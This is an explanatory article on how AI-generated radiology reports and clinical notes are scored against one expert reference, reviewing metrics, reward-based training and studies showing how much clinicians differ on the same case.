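# Scoring specialised text against a single expert reference when experts differ

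## How a generated report is scored against one expert's report

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of what an X-ray or scan shows. It usually has a findings section, which describes the images, and an impression, which gives the conclusions that matter for treatment. Vision-language models, which take images as input and produce text, can now draft such reports. Most research on drafting reports this way concerns chest X-rays, because hospitals have released large collections of them with the accompanying reports.

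Developers need to know whether a new version of a system writes better reports than the last one. A test set can hold thousands of cases, and the test has to run again after every change, so researchers don't ask a radiologist to read every draft. Instead, they compare each draft with a reference, which is the report a radiologist wrote about the same images. They do this with a reference-based metric, a program or model that takes the two texts and returns a number for how well they agree. Most test sets have one reference per case, and scoring against it is called single-reference scoring. Systems that write consultation notes or answer medical questions are often tested the same way, with one clinician's note or answer as the reference.

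### Where the reference comes from

Much of the work on chest X-rays uses MIMIC-CXR, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) described in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*. It holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies. Each study is one examination, often with a frontal and a side view. The 65,379 patients all came through the emergency department of one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016.

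Each study has one report because the hospital needed only one. A practising radiologist looked at the images and dictated the report into speech-recognition software as part of routine care, not as a reference answer for a test. The radiologist also had a short note on the patient's condition and any earlier images, information that a model may lack. The nine models that Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *Reporting Practice Matters* received only the current examination, so they could not make the comparisons with earlier images that a reference report can contain.

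Before releasing the reports, Johnson and colleagues removed headers, electronic signatures and names to protect patients. The remaining text is short, averaging about 145 words in a sample of 2,238 reports, and users of the data cannot use signatures to tell whether two reports came from the same radiologist. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software package that gathers the field's metrics, describes two other collections with the same form. CheXpert Plus has 223,462 pairs of images and reports, and ReXGradient-160K has 160,000 pairs from 79 American sites.

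Each study already has an archived report, but adding a second reference for every study would mean paying radiologists to read all the images again. Having radiologists grade model outputs is also expensive, and *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls that cost prohibitive at scale.

### What the metrics compare

Metrics don't take the X-ray as input, so the score reflects the patient only through the reference. Most metrics return a value between 0 and 1, which researchers average over the test set to rank models.

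The oldest metrics count shared words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is based on the share of the output's short word sequences that also occur in the reference. BLEU-2, the version common in radiology, uses sequences of at most two words. ROUGE measures how much of the reference the output recovers, and its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps.

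BERTScore can give credit for wording that differs from the reference. A pretrained language model turns each word of both texts into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The metric then adds up the similarities between the output's embeddings and the reference's, so "cardiomegaly" can get some credit where the reference has "enlarged heart".

Metrics made for radiology extract the clinical content of each report and then compare it. CheXbert, a labelling model, assigns each report to any of 14 categories, such as pneumonia, pleural effusion or "no finding". CheXbert-F1 measures how well the two sets of labels agree, and SembScore compares the vectors CheXbert uses to represent the two texts. RadGraph-F1 covers more of the report's content. A trained model converts each report into a graph that links clinical entities (anatomical structures and observations)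 by the relations between them. The score combines the share of the generated report's graph that appears in the reference graph with the share of the reference graph that appears in the generated one. RaTEScore also compares entities, but it allows for synonyms and gives more weight to diagnostically important terms.

The current version of RadCliQ combines BLEU, BERTScore, SembScore and RadGraph-F1 into a single estimate of report quality. Its makers fitted a linear formula to counts of errors that radiologists found. A lower RadCliQ score is better, so many papers print the reciprocal, 1/RadCliQ.

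The newest family consists of LLM judges, large language models that grade an output, here with the reference in view. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained one on 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports that GPT-4 had marked. Given a reference and an output, the model lists the findings on which they match and counts errors of six types: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier study that the reference lacks, and an omitted comparison. It also separates clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. The score is

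GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

so four matches and one significant error give 0.8, and an output with no match gets 0. CheXprompt, another judge, has a GPT model count errors of the same six types. CRIMSON, which dates from 2026, runs from −1 to 1 and leaves normal findings out of the score by design.

None of these families has displaced the others. In 2025, Xu and colleagues still counted BLEU and ROUGE among the most common metrics. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* found that most studies add a clinical metric, usually one based on CheXbert or its predecessor CheXpert, though they compute it in different ways. The public leaderboard that *ReXrank* (2024) introduced shows eight metrics, with RadCliQ as the default. By September 2026, its ranking for the findings section listed 29 models,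 according to Jeong and colleagues.

*CARE-X* (2026), which presents a chest X-ray model of that name, also reports eight metrics side by side. On MIMIC-CXR, the same set of outputs from MedVersa, an earlier model, scores 0.209 on BLEU, 0.448 on BERTScore, 0.273 on RadGraph-F1 and 0.374 on GREEN. Before reinforcement learning, CARE-X scores higher than MedVersa on BLEU (0.234) and RaTEScore but lower on GREEN (0.351) and RadGraph-F1 (0.251). Reporting several metrics guards against the quirks of any one of them, but not against the quirks of the reference, because all eight compare the output with the same text.

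### From score to training signal

An automatic score can also be used to train models, as a reference-based reward. This is commonly done in two ways.

One is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a program assigns each a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded outputs more probable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research did this in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*. They argue that ordinary training, where a model learns to predict the reference word by word, passes on the phrasing of the data set along with the medicine, and that a reward built from clinical metrics should put the weight on facts. Starting from a model already trained in the ordinary way, they had it write 16 reports per case, scored each against the case's reference, and made the reports that did better than the rest of their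 group more probable. In the first stage the reward was

0.370 × BERTScore + 0.253 × SembScore + 0.377 × RadGraph-F1

with the weights taken from RadCliQ. The second stage added the term 1 ÷ (errors + 1), with a weight of 0.5, where the errors are CheXprompt's count. An error-free report earns 1 on this term, a report with one error 0.5. CheXprompt, too, counts errors relative to the reference.

Word overlap is also still used in rewards. The reward in *DobicVLM* (2026) is a weighted sum of four components: correct section headers (0.30), the share of a fixed list of anatomical terms that the report mentions (0.30), ROUGE-L between the generated impression and the reference's impression (0.35), and a suitable length (0.05). The paper describes ROUGE-L as auxiliary, but this overlap with one radiologist's wording is the only component that bears on whether the report fits the case. The other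 three depend only on the output, so a well-formed report about a different patient could score full marks on them.

The other way uses preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same case, with one marked as better. For general-purpose chatbots, people originally did the marking. Hein and colleagues used a metric instead. For each training case, they drew four reports from an existing model, CheXagent, and scored all four against the single reference with either GREEN or BERTScore. They marked the highest-scoring report as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. They dropped a case only if all four scores were equal, which happened in 1.6% of cases with GREEN and 0.04% with BERTScore.

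The pair records which report scored higher, but not by how much. A report that scores only slightly higher, perhaps because it happens to use the radiologist's word for something, counts as a winner just like one that correctly mentions a collapsed lung the other report omits. BERTScore almost never produces a tie, so nearly every case yields a pair, whether or not the four reports differ in anything a doctor would care about.

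The word "reference" has a second meaning here. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the baseline method for learning from such pairs, raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before the tuning. Technical papers call this copy the reference model. Hein and colleagues use both meanings, with the "Reference" column in their comparison of tuning algorithms concerning the frozen copy and "radiologist-written references" meaning the reports. The report is used to determine which output is preferred, and the frozen copy limits how far the tuned model drifts. "Starting model" is a clearer name for the copy and leaves "reference" for the expert's text.

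### What the score assumes

Both kinds of training treat a report as worse the more it differs from this particular reference. This is reasonable because a radiologist has already described the image in words, so a text-only judge can at least check a generated report against something a qualified person saw. A judge that could check the report directly against the X-ray would be better, but Hein and colleagues point out that a good one is hard to obtain.

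The assumption also affects how the metrics themselves are checked. Claims that a metric agrees with radiologists often rest on ReXVal, a data set of 200 report pairs from 50 MIMIC-CXR cases. Six radiologists counted the errors in each pair relative to the reference report, so they would count a correct finding as false if the original radiologist had left it out. Ostmeier and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a test in which two radiologists looked at the X-ray itself and chose between two generated reports. The test covered 100 pairs, which suggests how much scarcer this kind of evidence is.

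The assumption can fail because the reference is wrong. The radiologist may have overlooked a small nodule, or the dictation software may have dropped a "no". An output that describes the image correctly then loses marks. The solution is a better reference, for instance through a second reading.

Scoring against one report can also fail when that report is right, because other reports would have been right too. Jeong and colleagues describe radiologists who see the same findings but write reports that differ in terminology, format and level of detail. One lists every normal structure ("The lungs are clear", "There is no pleural effusion"), while another writes "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality". They count two reports as clinically equivalent if a treating physician would take the same findings from either and reach the same decisions. If an equivalent report scores badly, proofreading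 the reference won't help, because the reference contains no mistake. A larger test set can't be relied on to average the problem out either, because if the radiologists at one hospital share a habit of wording, a model that uses the same wording can score higher in case after case.

Two competent radiologists can disagree about whether a faint shadow is pneumonia, with nothing in the record to settle the matter. Their reports are not clinically equivalent, since they could lead to different treatment, but neither is demonstrably wrong. A single reference contains only the opinion of whichever radiologist was on duty.

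## How much clinicians differ when they write about the same case

Two clinicians can write different texts about the same patient for several reasons. For example, one may overlook a fracture that the other sees, or one may write longer reports. Most studies of disagreement combine these reasons in a single rate, so it helps to separate them before comparing rates.

### Four layers of difference

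The differences between two texts fall into four layers, illustrated here with chest X-ray reports.

| Layer | How the texts come to differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One writer overlooks something visible or gets a fact wrong | A report puts fluid on the left when it is on the right |
| Reading | The writers interpret the same evidence differently, and nothing settles the matter | One takes a faint shadow for pneumonia, the other for partly collapsed lung |
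| Selection | The writers agree on a fact, but only one records it | One mentions an old rib fracture, the other leaves it out |
| Wording | The writers record the same facts in different words, order or format | "No pleural effusion" in one report, "the pleural spaces are clear" in the other |

Choosing which findings to mention and how to word them is part of reporting practice, which Jeong and colleagues distinguish from the radiologist's interpretation of the image. Two reports that differ only in wording are clinically equivalent, but the effect of omitting a finding depends on what the finding is. Omitting a rib fracture that healed years ago makes no difference to the treating doctor, but if the report omits a small nodule, the doctor may fail to order a follow-up scan.

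Errors are hard to separate from differences of interpretation. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, notes that "error" implies a correct answer that nobody could dispute. Surgery or an autopsy sometimes supplies one. More often, radiologists judge a report to be in error if it departs substantially from the consensus of the writer's peers. Brady thinks that many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion, and he prefers to call them discrepancies. If a study has only two readers per case and they disagree, there is no consensus to compare them with, so the researchers can't tell an error from a minority reading.

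Errors are also easy to confuse with selection, because when a report omits a finding, the text alone doesn't show whether the radiologist overlooked it or decided it wasn't worth mentioning. According to Brady, in 60–80% of radiological errors the radiologist doesn't notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. In the rest, the radiologist notices it but misjudges what it means. He cites a review of 1,269 errors at a US Army medical centre, where 42% were visible abnormalities that the radiologist did not report, and another 22% arose because the radiologist stopped searching after finding a first abnormality.

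### What five GPs objected to in the same notes

General practice has one advantage over radiology for this research, because a recording of the consultation shows what the patient told the doctor. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of 57 mock consultations, each about ten minutes long, which clinicians had acted out from case cards. The clinician who ran each consultation also wrote a note on it. The study concerned the part of the note that records the patient's account, such as symptoms, medical history and home life.

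Five practising GPs, each with at least three years' experience, then worked through all 57 consultations. For each consultation, a GP listened to the recording, took notes, and read five candidate notes. Four came from summarisation models and one from the consulting clinician, but the researchers didn't tell the GPs that a human had written any of them. The GP corrected each note until it was accurate and relevant, then listed the incorrect statements (sentences with a factual error when compared with the recording) and the omissions (medical facts that the note should have contained). The work took each GP about 30 hours and produced five sets of judgements on 285 notes, plus 285 notes that the GPs had taken for their own use.

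Under the instructions, clumsy grammar, repetition and missing section labels didn't qualify as errors, so most differences in wording didn't affect the error counts. The counts still reflected differences in which content the GPs thought was needed, because each GP decided what a note should contain.

Moramarco and colleagues measured agreement on the counts with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

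Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if the reviewers agree perfectly and around 0 if they agree no better than chance. Krippendorff gives 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value. The five GPs reached 0.541 for incorrect statements and 0.374 for omissions. For counts, the formula uses the squared difference between two reviewers' numbers, so a GP who always lists three more omissions than a colleague lowers alpha even if both rank the notes in the same order. This fits the paper's explanation that some of the GPs took thorough notes themselves and others documented only the most important facts.

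Agreement varied widely between pairs of reviewers, which the overall figure does not show. For the number of omissions, alpha was 0.543 between GPs 2 and 5 but −0.024, slightly worse than chance, between GPs 2 and 4. Even GPs 2 and 5, who agreed best on how many omissions there were, agreed little on which ones. The words they entered as omissions overlapped by only 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for the whole group (0.268).

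Some of that low overlap probably comes from differences in wording. When two GPs objected to the same incorrect phrase, they both copied it from the note, so their text was identical. An omitted fact wasn't in the note, so each GP had to put it in their own words. That may partly explain why the overlap was higher for incorrect statements, at 0.431.

The GPs also found fault with the consulting clinicians' notes, marking an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in each, compared with 3.9 and 6.6 in the models' notes. The models' notes had three times as many incorrect statements as the clinicians', but only 1.7 times as many omissions. This is probably because any note lacks something that some reviewer would have included, which raises the omission count for good and bad notes alike. Moramarco and colleagues accept that differences in style could account for the clinicians'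 omissions. They were more concerned about the incorrect statements, and asked the clinician who supervised the study to check two of the human notes against the recordings.

One note was about a man with three days of diarrhoea. His doctor wrote that he was also vomiting, "mainly bilous" (bilious, or containing bile), and that his wife and children were vomiting too. The GPs marked both statements as incorrect, and the supervising clinician agreed. The patient had said that one child had vomited a little and that his wife and other child had no symptoms. The supervising clinician put this down to ordinary human error by a doctor who had heard a lot of detail, and it belongs in the error layer.

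"Bilious" is harder to classify. The patient never said it, so the statement is wrong by the study's rule, which compares notes with the recording. But the supervising clinician thought the doctor may have written it out of habit, since doctors can use the word by convention for vomit that shows no warning signs. If so, the doctor understood the patient correctly, and the difference is one of wording. A colleague who took the word literally could still wrongly suspect a blocked bowel, because bile in vomit can be a sign of one. The paper's appendix lists the line as a critical error, meaning one that could lead to legal liability, but the correction there also adds that the vomiting had stopped after the first day, which the note had left out.

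The other note was about a patient with a cough who also had diabetes and high blood pressure. According to the note, the patient couldn't remember the last check-up for either condition and didn't test their blood sugar at home. The supervising clinician found nothing incorrect in the note, and neither did two of the five GPs. A third marked only the abbreviation "DM", for diabetes mellitus. The remaining two objected to the statements about check-ups and home testing.

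On the recording, the patient said that their diabetes was generally well controlled, that they had had a blood test three weeks earlier, and that they couldn't remember their last blood pressure check. The doctor had inferred that the patient did not test at home, which by convention indicates how severe the condition is. Whether a plausible inference belongs in a record of the patient's account is a matter of judgement, so that part of the dispute is about interpretation. The objection about the diabetes check-up looks fair, however, given the recent blood test. The supervising clinician's verdict is one more opinion, and two notes are too few to show how many of the 1.3 incorrect statements per note were real errors.

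### Radiologists grading other radiologists' reports

Researchers ask other radiologists to grade an X-ray report against the image, because no recording shows what the report should have contained. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, did this for 478 patients who came to the emergency department of a Seoul hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms. For each X-ray, three thoracic radiologists graded five AI-generated reports and the original report from routine care, in random order and without knowing which was which.

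One of their measures was RADPEER, a scale that the American College of Radiology developed for radiologists to check each other's work. A grade of 1 means that the reviewer agrees with the report, 2 means that the report contains an understandable miss, and 3 means that it contains an unacceptable one. The reviewer adds "a" if the miss is clinically insignificant and "b" if it is significant. For example, a report that overlooks a subtle but important nodule might get 2b, and one that overlooks an obvious collapsed lung might get 3b.

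The original reports received 1,434 grades, three for each patient. Of these, 13.9% were 3b and 30.3% were either 2b or 3b. On a separate clinical acceptability scale, the reviewers were willing to use the original report unedited in 43.5% of assessments, and with at most minor edits in 74.3%.

Some of these discrepancies are probably differences in what the radiologists chose to report. The original reports had a median length of five words, which is normal in Korea. The patients also had CT scans on the same day, which showed an enlarged heart in 75 of them. The original X-ray reports mentioned it for only 16 of the 75. Each of the five AI models reported it for between 52 and 65, which suggests that it was usually visible on the X-ray, although the models also raised more false alarms. It seems unlikely that the radiologists failed to see it in all 59 remaining patients. Many may have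 thought it unimportant for someone who had come in with a fever. A RADPEER grade doesn't show whether the writer missed a finding or left it out on purpose.

The setting may have affected the rates as well. Residents wrote most of the original reports until early 2024, when a strike by junior doctors left board-certified radiologists to read the emergency X-rays on top of their usual work. The 3b rate was higher for these more senior radiologists (15.8%) than for the residents (13.3%), and Lim and colleagues suspect that the extra workload hurt performance. On the other hand, some of the radiologists may have seen the CT scan before finalising their report, which would have made the report look better. The side-by-side format could also have made the graders stricter, since a grader who has just read about an enlarged heart in one report may notice that the next one doesn't mention it.

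Grades like these show how often reviewers object, but not whether they object to the same things. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) examines this using data from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 chest X-ray studies, three to each report, without knowing whether a report was the original or came from a model called MAIRA-X. They corrected whatever they thought was wrong and graded each report 1 (critical error), 2 (clinically insignificant error) or 3 (acceptable).

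The three reviewers accepted 84.5% of the original reports without changes, nearly twice the share in Seoul, but they rarely flagged the same problems. Of the 302 incorrect sentences or omissions flagged in the original reports, 258 (85.4%) were flagged by only one reviewer. The same was true of 295 of the 369 (80.0%) in MAIRA-X's reports. Agreement on the overall scores was moderate, with a Kendall's W of 0.44, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means that all reviewers rank the reports identically.

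Even these figures overstate the agreement, because Sharma and colleagues counted two reviewers as agreeing if they changed the same sentence, or if both added something missing to the same report, regardless of what they wrote. In one case, the reviewers disagreed about what the image showed. The original report described no consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material, as in pneumonia) and a heart of normal size. One reviewer saw a shadow in the right lower lung that might be an infection. Another saw a shadow behind the heart and thought the heart was enlarged, and the third changed nothing.

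In another case, one reviewer added a healed fracture of the upper arm, another added that there was no free air under the diaphragm, and the third was satisfied with the report as it stood. The reviewers differed only in which minor facts they wanted on record. Under the study's counting rule, two reviewers agreed in both cases.

If only one of three reviewers flags a problem, the other two may have missed it, or the lone reviewer may have an unusual opinion. To find out which, the three most senior radiologists re-examined every case in which someone had flagged a critical error and decided by majority. The share of reports with a critical error fell from 3.0% to 1.2% for the original reports and from 4.7% to 3.1% for MAIRA-X. The review could only lower these rates, because the panel didn't search the other cases for critical errors that everyone had missed. But the rate fell by more than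 half for the original reports and by about a third for MAIRA-X, so the critical errors flagged in radiologists' reports seem to have been matters of opinion more often than those flagged in the model's.

### Reading the same patient again

In repeat-reading studies, radiologists interpret images that someone has already reported, and researchers compare the two interpretations. In the stricter studies, the radiologists don't know the earlier result.

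Brady lists studies of radiological error and disagreement going back to 1949, and the rates vary widely. In one, two observers had major disagreements on 5–9% of emergency X-rays. In another, interpretations of CT scans of cancer patients conflicted in 31–37% of cases, with consequences for treatment in up to 23%. The choice of second reader matters too. When specialist neuroradiologists re-read CT and MRI scans that general radiologists had reported, they found major discrepancies in 13% and minor ones in 21%. Clinical information had a smaller effect in a study where five experienced radiologists reported the same X-rays twice, five months apart. They were 77% accurate without it and 80% accurate with it.

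Abujudeh and colleagues (2010), at Massachusetts General Hospital, also compared radiologists with themselves. As Brady describes it, three experienced abdominal radiologists re-read 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports. A colleague had reported 30 of the scans, and the reader had reported the other 30. The new readings had major discrepancies with the colleague's report in 26% of cases and with the reader's own in 32%.

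With so few scans, the gap between 26% and 32% means little. More surprisingly, the radiologists agreed with themselves no better than with their colleagues. Lapses of attention and borderline findings can explain why someone contradicts their own earlier report, but differences in training or expertise can't. Some of the apparent disagreement between experts would therefore remain if a single expert wrote every report, and an expert who wrote a reference might have concluded something different on another day.

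These studies reduce each pair of interpretations to agreement or disagreement. *Variability in diagnostic error rates of 10 MRI centers* (2017) gives a fuller picture because Richard Herzog and his colleagues compared whole reports finding by finding. Ten centres scanned the lower back of the same 63-year-old woman within three weeks, and each reported on its own scan. She had back pain and symptoms from a nerve root on her right side.

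The ten reports contained 49 distinct findings, each a particular abnormality at a particular level of the spine. No finding appeared in all ten reports, and only one appeared in nine. About a third (32.7%) appeared in a single report. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20. Like alpha, it corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

The woman also had reference scans immediately before and after the ten visits. Two of the authors, spine radiologists from different institutions, read these scans independently and then agreed on a diagnosis. The average report lacked 10.9 of the 25 findings in that diagnosis and included 1.6 that the two radiologists had not found.

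Herzog's team counted all of these as errors of interpretation. The imbalance between missing and added findings suggests that selection also played a part. A radiologist may notice a slight disc bulge in a 63-year-old spine but leave it out as ordinary wear, and the researchers would count that as a miss. Wording doesn't affect these numbers, because the researchers compared findings rather than sentences. Error, reading, selection and any differences between the ten scans all contribute to them.

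The study covers only one patient, and the researchers set out to test their own belief that quality differs between centres. According to *HSS study underscores consequence of diagnostic errors for lumbar spine conditions* (Becker's Spine), the Quality Research Institute of the company Spreemo Health funded the study, and Herzog was the institute's executive director. The size of the disagreement may therefore not be typical. The study is unusual because it collected ten complete reports on the same patient from ten separate centres.

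### Judging a report is not the same as writing one

Most of the clinicians in the other studies judged or corrected a colleague's text rather than writing their own. A reviewer can accept a report they would have written differently, as long as nothing in it is wrong and nothing important is missing. The Mayo reviewers left 84.5% of the original reports unchanged, but they could have written quite different ones from scratch.

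Seeing a colleague's report can also influence the reviewer's opinion. In *Role of Augmented Reality in Tertiary Care*, which draws on interviews with hospital specialists, one participant said of scans that a colleague had already reported, "usually I just look at what they've said, because I'm always going to agree". Another said they would change a colleague's interpretation if they disagreed with it. The interviews suggested that uncertainty was greatest between departments or hospitals, so reviewers from the writer's own department may object to less than outsiders would. These few remarks don't show how common such deference is.

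Extra information can also make reviewers find more. Brady cites a study of old mammograms from women who later turned out to have breast cancer. Reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they read them blind, and in 75% when they knew about the later findings. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a suggestion in one report and then looks for it on the image may be more likely to find it.

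Reviews hardly show differences in wording, because a reviewer who would have written "heart size is normal" has no reason to correct "unremarkable cardiac silhouette". *Investigating the impact of structured reporting on the linguistic standardization* provides indirect evidence of how much wording varies. It represented radiology reports as vectors (lists of numbers) and measured how widely reports of the same type were scattered. After radiologists in body and chest imaging moved from free text to structured templates, the scatter fell by 27.4% between 2014 and 2019. It fell by 54.7% for CT scans of patients with multiple injuries, and by 88.2% for one type of MR angiography, where radiologists filled in the template by pointing and clicking. Neuroradiologists kept writing free text, and the scatter of their reports didn't change between 2014 and 2018.

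These reports were about different patients, so part of the scatter reflects real medical differences. Some templates also had normal findings already filled in, which affects what the reports included as well as how they were worded. But patients presumably didn't become more alike over those five years, so most of the reduction in scatter probably came from changes in reporting practice.

Measuring all four layers directly would require several clinicians to independently write full free-text reports on the same case. Few studies have collected such reports. The 285 notes that the GPs took for Moramarco and colleagues come close, with five independent notes on each of 57 consultations. However, the GPs wrote them to help with reviewing, not for a patient's record. The notes list the most important points, sometimes in more detail than a normal note, so they may differ from one another in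 different ways than everyday clinical notes do.

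## What one clinician's answer scores against another's

An average ROUGE-L score of 0.45 for a model's answers means little by itself. Only an answer that repeats the reference word for word scores 1, and no second clinician would write that. A more useful comparison is the expert-against-expert score, which is what a qualified colleague would score on the same cases with the same metric. It puts the differences between clinicians on the same scale as the model's results.

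### Scoring an expert as if a machine had written the text

The procedure needs texts by at least two experts on each case. With answers from three clinicians, A, B and C, it works like this:

1. Take A's answer out of the references and score it against B's and C's, exactly as if a model had written it.
2. Put A's answer back, take out B's, and score that against A's and C's. Then do the same with C's.
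3. Average the three scores, and then average over all the cases.

The model's output has to be scored against the same number of references as the clinicians' answers were. A clinician's answer can't be its own reference, so with three clinicians each answer has only two references, while the model's output could be scored against all three. The extra reference can raise the score of the same output. BLEU, for example, gives credit for a word sequence that occurs in any of the references, so an extra reference adds sequences that the output could match. Max scoring keeps only the output's highest score against any single reference, so another reference can raise the result but never lower it. Mean scoring averages over the references, so an extra one gives no built-in advantage.

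The number of references can change a score substantially. In the 2002 paper that introduced the BLEU metric, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues scored a human translator on about 500 sentences from news stories. The translator got 0.257 against two reference translations and 0.347 against four.

The solution is to score the model against two references at a time as well, leaving out each clinician in turn. Suppose the similarity is 0.5 between A's and B's answers, 0.3 between A's and C's, and 0.4 between B's and C's. Under max scoring, the three clinicians get 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, an average of 0.47. Suppose also that a model's answer has a similarity of 0.5 to A's, 0.3 to B's and 0.4 to C's. Against all three references, the model gets 0.5 and appears to beat the clinicians. Against two at a time, it gets 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, which averages the same 0.47 as the clinicians.

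### Three clinicians' answers about the same wound

Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for medical answers in *MORQA*, a collection for testing metrics. It contains patients' questions in English and Chinese, with answers by medical professionals. The experiment used the wound-care questions, which patients send with photographs. In one example, a patient writes that a deep cut from a fall is still red and swollen after a month and a half. The medical professional suspects an infection and advises the patient to go to urgent care for antibiotics.

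The test set has 93 wound-care questions with three clinicians' answers to each. The researchers held out one answer and scored it against the other two. They also had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, answer the questions, and scored its answers against all three references. One metric was an LLM judge, also GPT-4o. Its English instructions were to give 1 to a complete and correct answer, 0.5 to an incomplete but partly correct one, and 0 to an incomplete one that might contain wrong advice. Human experts also assessed the answers.

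| | Clinicians, English | GPT-4o, English | Clinicians, Chinese | GPT-4o, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0.123 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.496 |
| BERTScore | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.552 | 0.615 | 0.660 | 0.783 |
| Human experts | 0.975 | 0.863 | 0.975 | 0.661 |

Experts accepted 97.5% of their colleagues' answers, but the same answers scored only 0.435 on ROUGE-L in English. Even the LLM judge, which should be able to allow for differences in wording, gave them an average of only 0.552 out of 1. This result doesn't depend on how the researchers treated GPT-4o. They don't state whether they held out each of the three answers in turn, but they probably did, because the judge's average fits 154 points from 279 grades, three per question.

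GPT-4o also outscored the clinicians on all four metrics in both languages, although the human assessments favoured the clinicians. This second result is much less secure, partly because GPT-4o had more references. Its English BLEU score was a third higher than the clinicians'. Papineni's translator gained about as much (35%) from having four references instead of two, so the third reference may explain a good part of GPT-4o's lead on BLEU. On BERTScore, the English lead was only 0.0006, so almost any correction could remove it.

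The effect of a third reference is harder to predict with an LLM judge. It gives an answer another text to agree with, but it may also contain details that the answer lacks. In an example from the paper, another judge, DeepSeek-V3, gave half marks to an answer about a reopened wound on the sole of the foot. It found no incorrect advice but marked the answer down for omitting details in the references, such as salicylic acid and new shoes. Yim and colleagues ran judges with one, two and three references, but they measured how well the grades tracked human ratings, not whether more references raised the grades.

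GPT-4o was also grading its own answers and may have favoured text in its own style. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges elsewhere in the study, but report only GPT-4o's grades for this comparison. A preference for its own style can't explain the BLEU or ROUGE-L results, because those metrics just count matching words.

Chance is another possible explanation, as the set is small and the results come without confidence intervals. If the judge's grades have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, an average over 93 questions has a standard error of about 0.04. GPT-4o's lead with the judge was 0.063 in English, not much more than the standard error, and 0.124 in Chinese. The most striking gap in the table, on ROUGE-L in Chinese, is the least meaningful, because ROUGE-L had practically no correlation with the human ratings across the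 study's three models' Chinese wound-care answers.

The human assessments are also hard to compare, because the two figures measure different things. The clinicians' 0.975 is the share of answers that a colleague found acceptable. GPT-4o's 0.863 looks like an average of grades of 0, 0.5 and 1, since two doctors graded each English answer and 160.5 points out of 186 gives that value. If so, anywhere from 86% to 100% of the answers could have earned at least half marks. In Chinese, a single rater with medical training but no current practice graded GPT-4o's answers for consistency with the references, so the 0.661 again partly measures similarity to the references. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4o's answers were worse than the clinicians'. But the metrics alone would suggest that they were better, and the human assessments don't support that.

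### Radiologists' reports on the same scan

*AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two neuroradiologists' reports, using each one's text as the only reference for the other's. The radiologists, with 25 and 10 years of experience, reported the same 30 brain scans twice, first with software that showed them the location and size of possible tumours, then without it after a three-week break. Their reports were more alike when they used the software on all three similarity metrics: ROUGE-L, BERTScore and Sentence-BERT, which compares embeddings of whole sentences.

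Some of this may reflect better interpretation, because with the software both radiologists reported fewer tumours that weren't there, though they found no more of the real ones. Hong and colleagues warn that similarity does not measure report quality, and that both radiologists may simply have stayed close to the information on the screen. The study is small, and several of its authors are affiliated with the software's developer, but it suggests that the expert-against-expert score depends on working conditions as well as on the experts. Radiologists who share a template or a software tool will probably score higher against each other than colleagues who write free text, even if they are no better at their job. A score from one hospital's reports is therefore a poor benchmark for a model tested on another's.

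Researchers can also ask radiologists whether they agree with a text, instead of measuring how similar it is to their own. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation*, showed four radiologists a total of 40 chest X-rays with sentences about the findings. Some sentences were the originals from MIMIC-CXR, and others came from a system that measures heart size or from a language model that had paraphrased the originals. Two radiologists rated each sentence, without knowing its source, as "agree", "partially agree", "disagree" or "unsure".

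On the strict measure, which separates full from partial agreement, the radiologists agreed with the MIMIC sentences at a rate of 0.624 and with the machine's at 0.545. On the relaxed measure, which counts full and partial agreement as the same, the order reversed, with 0.845 for MIMIC and 0.929 for the machine. The two radiologists who rated the same sentence agreed with each other at a rate of 0.487 (strict) or 0.864 (relaxed). None of these figures measures text similarity, but they show why a machine's result needs a human one for comparison. The machine's strict score of 0.545 looks less poor beside the 0.624 for sentences written by practising radiologists.

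### Reviewers of the same scientific paper

Peer review provides a comparison from outside medicine, because several experts independently criticise the same paper. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, collected the reviews of 3,096 papers in Nature-family journals and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They had GPT-4 write its own feedback on each paper, then list the criticisms in every review and match those that made the same point. They then calculated what share of one reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review.

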